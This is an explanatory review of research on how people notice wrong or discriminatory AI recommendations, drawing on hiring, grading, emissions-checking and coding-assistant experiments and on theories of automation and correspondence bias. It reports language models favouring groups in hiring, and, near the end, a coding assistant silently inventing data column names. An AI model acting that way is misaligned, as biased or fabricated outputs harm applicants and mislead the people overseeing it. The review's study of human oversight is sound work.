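# Cognitive biases in how people recognise abnormal AI recommendations

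## What is an abnormal AI recommendation, and how is its recognition measured?

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, banks use them to assess borrowers, and hospitals use them to read scans. The person is there partly as a safeguard against wrong or unfair recommendations, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that a human presence alone is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. How well the safeguard works depends partly on how people explain what they see and how they treat evidence against their existing beliefs.

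*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gave 528 people a hiring task similar to a recruiter's. Participants read a job description, five résumés and an AI system's recommendations, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. The researchers simulated the AI and built a preference for one racial group into some of its recommendations. Most experiments in this field plant faults in the same way, so they show how people respond to faults but reveal little about how often faults occur in systems in real use.

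### Three kinds of abnormality

For a recruiter who screens many résumés with an AI system, the most obvious fault is an error on a single case. For example, the system might misread a line of a résumé and recommend someone who lacks the licence the job requires. The recruiter already has all the information she needs to catch this mistake.

A recommendation can also rest on a feature that should not count, such as the candidate's surname or the typeface of the résumé. This fault can occur even when the recommendation is correct. The system may pick the best of the five candidates because of his surname, and a recruiter who checks only whether the candidate is good will not notice the fault.

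The most serious cases involve a protected feature, which is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, that decisions cannot lawfully or fairly be based on. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) explains that the US doctrine of disparate treatment requires an intention to discriminate, which most real cases of algorithmic discrimination would lack, while the EU's principle of direct discrimination is based on the grounds for the decision.

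*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), reviewing earlier work on commercial hiring tools, notes that a group can still come off worse when the protected feature is missing from the system's inputs. This usually happens through a proxy feature, which seems neutral but is correlated with the protected one. For example, where women take most of the parental leave, a gap in employment is correlated with sex.

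Another kind of abnormality is a discriminatory pattern that is visible only across cases. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally qualified, and the system recommends 60% of group A and 48% of group B. It turns down 52 of every 100 applicants from group B, 12 more than it would at group A's rate, and there may be nothing in any single file to show which 12. A recruiter can read every résumé with care, find a respectable reason for each rejection, and still miss the pattern because she has not compared the two groups. By the usual sample-size calculation, a test at the 5% level would need roughly 270 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap.

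A gap of 12 percentage points in interview rates is realistic. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites an audit by Karvonen and Marks in which language models, given realistic hiring context, favoured Black and female candidates by up to that much. Other audits in the same review found different biases. In one, models favoured White over Hispanic applicants. In another, covering about 361,000 résumés, they gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. An overseer therefore cannot count on knowing in advance which group a model will disadvantage.

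For these reasons, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from oversight that uses aggregate data over days or weeks. They place the monitoring of group fairness in the second category. The legal paper *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) similarly observes that discrimination against one individual may be hard to detect, while disparities between groups become visible across the whole population.

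Group totals can also mislead. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, told 448 Americans about a school principal who hired half of a pool of equally qualified teachers. Women made up 20% of the pool, 20% of those hired and 20% of those rejected, so by the study's definition the principal had not discriminated. Participants who saw the make-up of the hired group judged him biased against women, while those who saw the make-up of the rejected group judged him biased against men. Both sets of participants seem to have compared the figure they saw with an even split and ignored the other figure, which they could easily have worked out.

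### Noticing, finding the cause, overriding

Here, "recognition" means noticing that a recommendation is abnormal. It does not include finding out why or overriding the recommendation. A recruiter can do any one of these without the others. She may notice that the system has passed over a strong candidate but wrongly blame a software glitch. She may suspect the recommendation is abnormal but follow it because she has only four minutes to decide. Or she may override a biased recommendation without noticing anything wrong, because she preferred another candidate.

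*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older definition that separates noticing an unfair decision from explaining it. An observer first works out what a fair decision would have been and compares it with the actual one. If the two differ, the observer looks for a cause, and calls the decision discriminatory only if the cause appears to be the affected person's group membership.

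Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, found the same gap with a dashboard that shows how a job-matching algorithm treats different groups. Of 70 human-resources employees and job seekers, 42 correctly wrote down the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. Their understanding of the fairness measures on the screen did not predict whether they succeeded. When later asked to name another attribute that might have influenced the bias, only ten people opened the page designed for that task. The dashboard puts the worst scores in plain view, so the participants had far more help noticing bias than a recruiter with a pile of résumés would have.

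Designers often attach an explanation to each recommendation to help people identify the cause. A feature-based explanation shows how much each input contributed to the output, such as how much eight years' experience raised a candidate's score and how much an employment gap lowered it. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output, for instance that the system would have recommended the candidate if the gap had been under six months. The dashboard in Verheyden and colleagues' study applied counterfactual reasoning to whole groups, showing the share of candidates whose recommendation would change if a sensitive attribute such as sex were switched. This check is well suited to detecting direct reliance on a protected feature, but it can miss a proxy. If a system uses only the employment gap, switching the recorded sex without changing the gap will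 not affect the recommendation.

Researchers have several ways to measure all this, and the choice matters, because each captures a different stage.

Fairness ratings, in which people score how fair or discriminatory a system seems, come closest to measuring a general impression that something is wrong. They do not record what the person noticed, and the wording of the facts can change them considerably, as it did for Hsee and Li's participants.

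Free-text answers are better at separating noticing from identifying the cause, because respondents have to name the fault themselves, whereas a multiple-choice list can supply it. But free-text answers can be ambiguous. Fourteen of Verheyden and colleagues' 70 participants gave unclear answers, typically writing "gender" where the correct answer was "female".

Agreement with the AI is the share of final decisions that match its recommendation. It measures only the last stage, whether the person overrode the system, and does so loosely, since someone may agree because she had already reached the same conclusion. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) therefore asks people for an answer both before and after the advice. It counts how often they switch to the AI's answer and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts it.

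Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong. To count it, a researcher has to know the right answer in each case. This is easy when the problem is a missing licence, but hard when it is a pattern across cases, because no single recommendation has to be wrong. Wilson and colleagues had matched their candidates' work histories for quality, so they measured how often people preferred White candidates under differently biased versions of the AI. Neither measure shows what people thought of the recommendations. In that experiment, people who thought the recommendations were poor could still be swayed by them under some conditions. Someone looking only at their choices would have concluded that they hadn't noticed a problem.

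When the judgement is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their initial judgement towards the AI's recommendation. For example, a recruiter scores a candidate at 40 out of 100, sees that the AI's score is 60, and settles on 50. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, which means she moved halfway to the AI's score. A value of 0 means she kept her original score, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. A recruiter who started at 58 and stayed there would have a weight of 0, whereas checking only how close her final score was to the AI's could make it look as if she had followed the advice.

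*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) uses the formula above, while *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) takes absolute values, so a recruiter who moves away from the advice, down to 30, scores −0.5 in the first study and 0.5 in the second. The ratio is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, and undefined when the two are equal. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) relies mainly on a pooled regression, which gives more influence to cases with a wide gap between the first estimate and the advice. More important for recognition, the weight of advice measures influence, so a high value is a bad sign only if the advice was faulty. Inferring that people told good advice from bad requires their weights for both.

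### Signal detection: telling faults apart, and being willing to flag them

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, measures how well people tell faulty recommendations from sound ones by scoring their responses to both. If only the faulty ones were scored, a recruiter who flagged every recommendation would get a perfect score, even if she couldn't tell the two apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the method for the oversight of AI, covering unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

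Flagging a faulty recommendation is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. Write H for the share of faulty recommendations that a person flags and F for the share of sound ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The quantity d′ is sensitivity, how well the person tells faulty from sound. A d′ of zero means that she flags both equally often. The quantity c, the criterion, describes how much evidence she needs before she flags anything. The higher it is, the more reluctant she is.

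Two recruiters, Ines and Paul, review the same recommendations.

| | Hits (H) | False alarms (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Paul | 0.40 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 0.80 |

Ines catches 50% more faulty recommendations than Paul, but both are equally able to tell a faulty recommendation from a sound one. Paul catches fewer because he wants more evidence before he objects. If he holds back because he fears slowing things down, training him to spot faults would not address the problem.

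Whether an employer should prefer Ines or Paul depends on the stakes and on how common faults are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are faulty. Ines catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 180 sound ones, while Paul catches 40 and wrongly flags 81. Ines's 20 extra catches come with 99 extra false alarms, so she is the better choice only if missing a fault is at least about five times as bad as raising a needless objection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for setting the threshold from how bad each kind of error is and how common faults are, and describes over-reliance as a threshold that lets too much through for the stakes. Someone who catches all five planted faults has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so the paper adds half a hit and divides by one more than the number of faults, which gives 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

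Jakob and colleagues applied the method to discrimination, using a human panel instead of an AI. In Study 1, 247 participants learned a rule for who deserved a pay raise and then each judged 256 panel decisions, some of which broke the rule by disadvantaging women or favouring men. Average sensitivity was 1.66 and the average criterion was 0.15, which corresponds to flagging about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones. Participants flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones, whether or not the decision was just. The criterion differed by about half a standard deviation between denied and granted raises, while sensitivity did not detectably differ in that study and differed slightly across the first three studies. The conditions probably favoured recognition, because participants had practised the rule and the instructions mentioned complaints about bias.

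The method also detects effects that accuracy does not show. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, with or without an AI's help. Those who saw AI recommendations needed less evidence to say yes, with criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without AI, but neither accuracy nor d′ differed reliably between conditions. A hit in that study is a correctly detected theme, so the result does not measure how well people flag bad advice. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice, and a negative c means that a person tends to go along with the AI. Comparing figures across studies therefore requires checking what counted as the signal in each.

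Discrimination is a harder problem because someone must choose the standard by which an output counts as unfair, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge. One common test divides a group's selection rate by that of the most favoured group and treats anything under 0.8 as a warning. The 48% and 60% above give exactly 0.8, so whether an overseer who flags this result scores a hit or a false alarm depends on which convention is used. And since the pattern exists only across cases, she has to flag a batch of recommendations or the system as a whole, which leaves far fewer trials from which to estimate her sensitivity.

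### Biases that can produce the same mistake

Correspondence bias is the tendency to explain behaviour by the actor's lasting qualities even when the situation is enough to explain it. For example, a recruiter might dismiss a system as incompetent when someone had given it an out-of-date job description. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept and remember information that fits what one already believes. Causal selection is picking one or a few of an outcome's many causes as "the" cause.

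Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) distinguish two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on a faulty suggestion without verifying it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alert. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find this surprising because overseers are probably prone to others.

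Automation bias is a response to the source of the advice and makes people more likely to accept it. The other three biases can also distort how people judge a human colleague's advice, and they do not always favour the machine. A recruiter with confirmation bias will accept a faulty recommendation that suits her and reject a sound one that does not. In practice the biases occur together, and the record of a recruiter accepting a faulty recommendation looks the same whichever bias caused it. To separate automation bias from confirmation bias, an experimenter has to show the same faulty recommendation to people whose beliefs it fits and to people whose beliefs it contradicts, and compare how often each group follows it.

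## How often do people catch wrong or discriminatory recommendations?

How often people catch a bad recommendation depends heavily on what is wrong with it. When people could check an AI's answer against a table on the same screen, they caught about four in five simple errors, but fewer than a third of the errors they could spot only by applying a definition. When an algorithm marked down applicants from one ethnic group, about two in five people later said that it had been biased. In other hiring experiments, people's choices moved towards the group the AI favoured, but the experiments recorded only those choices, so it is unclear how many people noticed the bias.

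### Errors that people can check

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Participants compared each figure, which was for a particular year and category of emissions, with a table from the report and marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Each participant checked ten figures. The first three were either all correct or all incorrect, and the analysis covers the other seven, four of which were incorrect.

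Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those in which the AI had given a real figure from the wrong year or category. The rate fell to 31% when they could find the error only by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% correctly judged a figure that was right but hard to recognise as such without knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Lack of knowledge explains both of these low rates. A habit of trusting the AI could explain why so many people missed the rule-based error, but it would have helped them with the correct figure.

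Because everyone had to give a verdict on every figure, these rates come close to measuring how often people recognised errors. However, none of the errors disadvantaged a particular group. Beck and colleagues also had no comparison group that worked without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the same mistakes people would have made on their own.

Professionals can miss an error even when they are given the information that reveals it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of its five answers were right, and asked what mark it deserved. For about half of the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers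 also randomly varied whether teachers were told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an algorithmic grading system.

The study then measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient mark (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

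With harsh marks, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds, which is where the paper's headline figure of 22% comes from. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label made no significant difference with lenient marks.

The label's effect is small compared with the error teachers made regardless of who had supplied the mark. Even when a colleague had supposedly given the harsh 5, the average teacher ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark, nearly half of the original mistake. Some of this error may be deliberate, since teachers commented at the end that a mark should take account of illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. A teacher who gave a 4 to work worth 2 may have had such circumstances in mind.

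The list made the fault easy to see, and nobody asked the teachers whether they had seen it, so the experiment measured compliance rather than whether teachers noticed the fault. Goulas and colleagues describe their estimates as capturing deference to the source, which is a narrower claim than the one in their title, that experts "miss" the errors.

### Choosing with a biased AI

A recruiter has no list of right answers to check recommendations against for a discriminatory pattern. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the fault in the recommendations was a preference between racial groups. The analysis covers 1,526 screening scenarios for 16 occupations. Half the occupations were well-paid and high-status, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and half were low-paid, such as housekeeper and usher. Each scenario had five candidates, all men. Two were White, two were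 similarly qualified and from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was unqualified, included to check that participants were paying attention.

With three places to fill, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. A random choice among the other four candidates would favour the White candidates half the time.

Each participant completed one scenario without AI and then three with it, in random order. In one of the three, the AI recommended one candidate from each group. In another, it was severely biased and recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. In the third, it was moderately biased. The researchers set the strength of the moderate bias by running the résumés through three real language models, which mostly preferred White candidates, and using the average preference or its reverse.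 Some participants saw biased recommendations that agreed with common stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the opposite.

The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and the estimated probability that participants did.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
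| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices between the groups were close to even when they had no AI or a balanced one. When the AI recommended only one group, they favoured that group 85% to 91% of the time. When the AI was moderately biased, the rate at which people favoured a group did not differ significantly from the AI's. The scenario without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have changed the later choices, but this would not explain why choices stayed close to even with balanced recommendations.

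These numbers measure only how often participants followed the AI. At the end of the study, participants were asked about the quality and importance of the recommendations, but not whether the AI had seemed to prefer one group. They also had an innocent reason to follow it, because with four similar candidates for three places, the AI's recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. The harm appears only when hundreds of people break ties in favour of the same group.

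Participants also could not have seen the moderate bias as a rate, because each saw it on only one screen. The severe version was easier to spot, with ticks beside both White candidates and crosses beside both Black ones, for example. But each participant saw that version only once too, and the balanced recommendations before or after it would have made the AI look fair.

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés. The test measured how quickly they paired racial groups with words such as "competent" and "unskilled". Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests could make people more resilient to biased AI, but the evidence for this is weak. The overall interaction between task order and job status was statistically significant,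 but none of the individual comparisons was. The 13% figure also averages over all the scenarios, including those without AI, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The test may simply have made people think about race before they chose, which could change whom they picked without helping them notice anything about the AI.

Data from a working recruitment platform suggest that human judgement can do better than this experiment implies. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates that recruiters had found by searching a database themselves, lists from an AI matching system, and lists from a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and results were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. This agrees with the near-even choices that Wilson and colleagues found without AI. However, the study compared only the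 make-up of the lists, so it does not show whether recruiters who build fair lists would also spot unfair ones.

### Noticing a bias and following it anyway

The simplest way to find out whether people noticed a bias is to ask them. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) did this in *Michael is better than Mehmet* with 260 German speakers, most with no experience in human resources. Participants reviewed eight applicants for each of two jobs in information technology. A supposed algorithm had scored every applicant from 0 to 100, and participants could change the scores before seeing the algorithm's two finalists. For half of the participants, applicants of apparently Turkish background scored 10 points below equally qualified Germans and were never finalists.

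When people were asked afterwards whether the algorithm had been biased in favour of German applicants, 54 of the 130 who had used the biased version said yes, as did 15 of the 130 who had used the unbiased version. If a similar share of the first group would have said yes regardless, about 39 people, or 30% of those exposed to the planted bias, said yes because of it. Even 30% may be too high an estimate of how many noticed the bias at the time, because the question named it and could have prompted people to see it in hindsight.

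Among participants given the biased algorithm, the size of a person's corrections to the scores did not predict whether she reported the bias. This group did make larger corrections on average, and participants overall tended to raise the Turkish applicants' scores and lower the Germans'. Many people may have fixed a score because it did not match the qualifications beside it, one applicant at a time, and so partly corrected a discriminatory pattern without noticing it.

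Conversely, of the 54 people who reported the bias, 11 had said they were satisfied with the finalists for the manager's job, and 14 with those for the software developer's. Some may have realised only when they were questioned later. Others presumably saw that the algorithm favoured Germans and still found its finalists acceptable.

Wilson and colleagues found that biased recommendations could strongly influence even people who thought the recommendations were poor. In this group, a severe bias against White candidates for high-status jobs made a White majority among those selected 44.6% less likely than without AI. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by 4% on average when it agreed with stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. The researchers suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to resist because it was more obvious,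 but this is a guess about what participants noticed, based on what they chose. These analyses were exploratory, and each participant gave a single rating for all the recommendations they had seen, including the balanced ones.

A large European experiment told people about the bias in advance. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group worked without AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat less. The researchers had trained both AIs on how 528 real people performed in the tasks that the applicants had to do.

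The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. They also showed the group how much importance the AI gave to each characteristic, and broke down each recommendation by characteristic, including gender.

Participants followed the discriminatory "generic" AI as often as the fair one, though they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grade put one applicant two steps ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone had favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. A weak influence can have these effects if it always favours the same groups over many choices, and the 477 people using the generic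 AI made more than 5,700.

This experiment also measured compliance. Participants received information they would otherwise have had to notice for themselves, and the experiment did not test how well they had taken it in. Even with this information, professionals followed the discriminatory AI no less than the fair one.

The participants had reasons to follow the AI recommendations. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Someone may therefore recognise that a system favours men and still follow it, because she believes her employer wants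 the best predictions and she has no instruction to the contrary.

Whether people follow a recommendation is therefore weak evidence of whether they noticed a bias in it. People followed biased recommendations even when they had reported the bias or been warned about it, and they corrected biased scores without reporting a bias.

### Effort, time and deference

Correspondence bias, confirmation bias and causal selection all concern how people interpret what they see. Someone might also let a faulty recommendation pass for simpler reasons, which would apply whatever that person believed about the AI or the applicants.

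One reason people object less often is that objecting takes work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. This group flagged fewer figures, missing more errors but also rejecting fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was no worse, and in the raw data it was slightly better, at 68% against 66%. The extra step seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. A company that makes its recruiters justify every override in writing could expect the same effect, and the drop in recorded objections would be weak evidence about the recruiters' judgement.

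A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, possibly because it was too small or seemed out of reach. Participants who saw three wrong figures from the AI at the start were no warier of it afterwards, which suggests that people did not quickly form an opinion of the AI and stick to it.

About 1,200 participants had answered questions on their attitudes to AI and automation a week before, and those with more favourable views missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The data cannot show whether this result came from deference to machines or from confirmation bias, since both would produce it. With confirmation bias, people who already believe that AI is reliable would tend to see each suggestion as confirming that belief.

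Time pressure is another possible explanation. Wilson and colleagues set a four-minute limit to match the pace of real screening, which left about one minute for each qualified résumé. Some participants were clearly not reading closely. In 345 of 2,300 scenarios, they picked the unqualified candidate, whose résumé described experience for a different job and whom the AI never recommended. The researchers excluded those scenarios from the analysis. But everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show how much better people would have done with more time.

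The other evidence on time is mixed. The platform data in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* link deliberation to fairer lists. In the emissions task, total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, though slower participants did better once the analysis controlled for attitudes and background. Slower participants also objected to more correct figures. People spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 seconds against 55), so the errors do not seem to have prompted a second look. More time probably helps when further reading can reveal the problem, but taking longer would not have helped anyone learn the accounting rule behind the figure that 79% got wrong.

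Deference to the AI is the explanation with the cleanest test. Goulas and colleagues kept the work and the mark the same and changed only the label. Their result supports a limited kind of deference, because teachers let a harsh mark stand more often if it was labelled as coming from an AI, but not a lenient one. This difference between harsh and lenient marks was significant. A general tendency to obey machines would have affected both. In the hiring experiment, people followed severely biased recommendations nearly as much when these went against stereotypes as when they matched them. Deference would explain this, but so would using the AI to break ties.

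It is much less certain why teachers deferred to the AI only when its mark was harsh. Teachers rated the source of the original mark on qualities such as ability and responsibility. The researchers calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect, and conclude that teachers left harsh AI marks alone because they thought the AI more competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Teachers also gave the ratings after marking, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the AI to fit what they had just done.

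Goulas and colleagues also suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. If so, the teachers were inferring the AI's lasting qualities from a single mark, which is close to correspondence bias. The experiment cannot separate this from ordinary deference, because it gave teachers no information about the circumstances that had produced the mark, such as a wrong answer key, so they had no chance to ignore that information.

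## Do users blame the AI for bad advice when the circumstances caused it?

Some users do blame the AI. In an example from *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* by Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), a coding assistant invented names for columns in a data file it couldn't access, and some programmers blamed the mistake on its poor understanding of programming. There is much less evidence that such explanations affect whether people catch a faulty recommendation. Leffrang and colleagues planned to ask what had caused the mistake only after the last task, when the programmers had already decided how far to follow the assistant.

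### Why observers overlook the situation

Psychologists first studied correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to character when the situation explains it, in how people judge one another. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris had American students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real opinion of him on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly for). When students believed the writer had chosen a side, their estimates averaged about 60 for favourable essays and about 17 for critical ones. Other students learned that the writer had been assigned a side, so the essay should have revealed little about the writer's opinion. Their estimates still averaged 44 and 23, a gap about half as large.

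*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes four mechanisms that produce the bias. The differences between them matter for AI because a remedy for one may not work for another.

Observers cannot allow for a situation they do not know about, a problem Gilbert and Malone call lack of awareness. It arises readily with AI because users rarely see all of a system's input. With coding assistants, users may not even know what kind of input to expect. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, point out that only some tools can search the web, run code or retrieve documents, and that these extensions are not always available. A programmer whose assistant could open her files yesterday may assume that it still can today.

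Observers may also know the situation but misjudge how people normally behave in it. In a 1977 study, Ross, Greene and House asked students to walk around campus wearing a signboard with a short message such as "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused put the figure at 33%. Each group also drew stronger conclusions about the character of people who chose differently. Someone who thinks any normal person would wear the sign will look for something odd in a person who refuses. Similarly, a user who expects an AI system to be right even when its input is incomplete will take an error as proof that the system is bad, although any system might have made the same one.

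Inflated categorisation is less intuitive because knowing the situation makes the bias worse. An observer who knows that a woman is answering embarrassing questions expects her to be nervous, and so sees an ambiguous fidget as acute anxiety. The anxiety then seems too strong for the questions to explain, so the observer concludes that she is an anxious person. A doctor who knows that a scan is blurred might read an ordinary expression of uncertainty in an AI report as confusion, and blame the system rather than the scan. Leffrang and colleagues left this mechanism out when they planned their experiment.

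Finally, people may infer a trait quickly and then fail to correct for the situation, because correction takes effort. In a 1988 experiment by Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, participants watched silent clips of a woman who looked anxious, with subtitles listing the topics she was discussing. Those who only watched made allowances when the topics were embarrassing, but those who also had to memorise the topics did not, even though the topics were the information they needed. Similarly, a recruiter with four minutes for five résumés could know that someone gave the system an out-of-date job description and still conclude that the system is poor. *Correspondence Bias: Measurement, Consequences, and Correction* reports that making situational information easier to process reduces the bias in the people most prone to it.

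### Is it always a mistake?

Walker, Smith and Vul (2015) argued that inferring character from constrained behaviour can be reasonable when the observer is unsure how strong the constraint was. A student who opposed Castro might have refused to write an essay supporting him, or written a half-hearted one. A convincing essay is therefore some evidence of sympathy, unless the instruction was so strong that everyone would have written an equally convincing one. A later paper, *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*, notes that researchers have proposed dozens of theories to explain why people draw these inferences even when they know the situation has constrained the action.

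The argument applies to AI with some force. Suppose that half of all coding assistants are careful and half are careless. Without the column names, a careful assistant invents some 30% of the time, and otherwise asks for them or produces code that looks them up. A careless one invents names 90% of the time. A programmer who sees invented names should raise her estimate that the assistant is careless from 50% to

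(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

The missing names contributed to the mistake whichever assistant she has, but the mistake is still evidence about the assistant. If both kinds invented names equally often, her estimate should stay at 50%, and blaming this particular assistant would be an error. So to show that a user is biased, a researcher has to know how other systems would have behaved with the same input.

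This objection does not account for all the evidence. In the signboard study, the two groups' estimates of how many people would agree could not both be right, so at least one group misunderstood the situation. In the 1988 experiment, the memorising task changed people's judgements even though they had no less information about the topics, which is hard to explain as careful inference under uncertainty.

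### A coding assistant without the column names

Leffrang and colleagues ran their experiment as a registered report, meaning that a journal's reviewers accepted the design before the researchers collected any data. According to the plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, participants in the United States who said they could program would complete three short Python tasks. For each task, they would write their own code and see a suggestion from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, after which they could revise their code. They would then learn what percentage of hidden tests their code and Copilot's had passed. They would earn £1, plus a bonus for every answer that passed all the tests. The final sample was 542 people.

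Both groups were to receive good advice in the first task, a warm-up, and in the third. In the second task, one group would receive bad advice and the other good advice. This sequence lets researchers compare how people treat bad advice with how they treat good advice that follows it.

The bad advice contained invented column names. In the plan's example, the task is to remove rows with missing values in the relevant columns of a file of job advertisements. The good suggestion lists five columns, including revenue and competitors. The bad one adds location, industry and sector. Copilot could use the code a participant had written but had no access to the data file, so it generated the names that seemed most likely. Participants could check the names against a picture of the data.

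The researchers argue that the missing context entirely explains the mistake, because the model did what it should and produced the most probable column names. They would therefore attribute a programmer's blame of the model to correspondence bias. This excuses too much, because an assistant could have produced code that lists the columns first, or a warning that the names were guesses. A tendency to fill gaps without warning is a lasting quality of a system, and a programmer has good reason to blame the system for it. She would be wrong only if she drew a broader conclusion, such as that the assistant does not understand Python.

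### What happened to advice-taking

The weight of advice is calculated from numbers, so the researchers had to adapt it for code. They planned to calculate three versions, comparing pieces of code by characters, by words and by meaning, and then average the results.

This measure is a poor guide to whether people recognised the fault. It rises when people change their code for any reason, even if the changes do not bring it closer to the suggestion. A programmer who copied the bad suggestion but caught the fault and deleted the three invented columns would still score close to 1. Test results for the final code would be more informative, and the plan included them as a secondary check.

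The main finding was that participants with higher AI literacy took less of the assistant's advice, especially when it was bad. AI literacy means the skills needed to evaluate AI critically and work with it effectively, and participants filled in a questionnaire on it before the tasks. In *Imperfections of Machine Learning* (2025), Leffrang describes this mistrust as beneficial when the advice is bad but a possible disadvantage when it is good.

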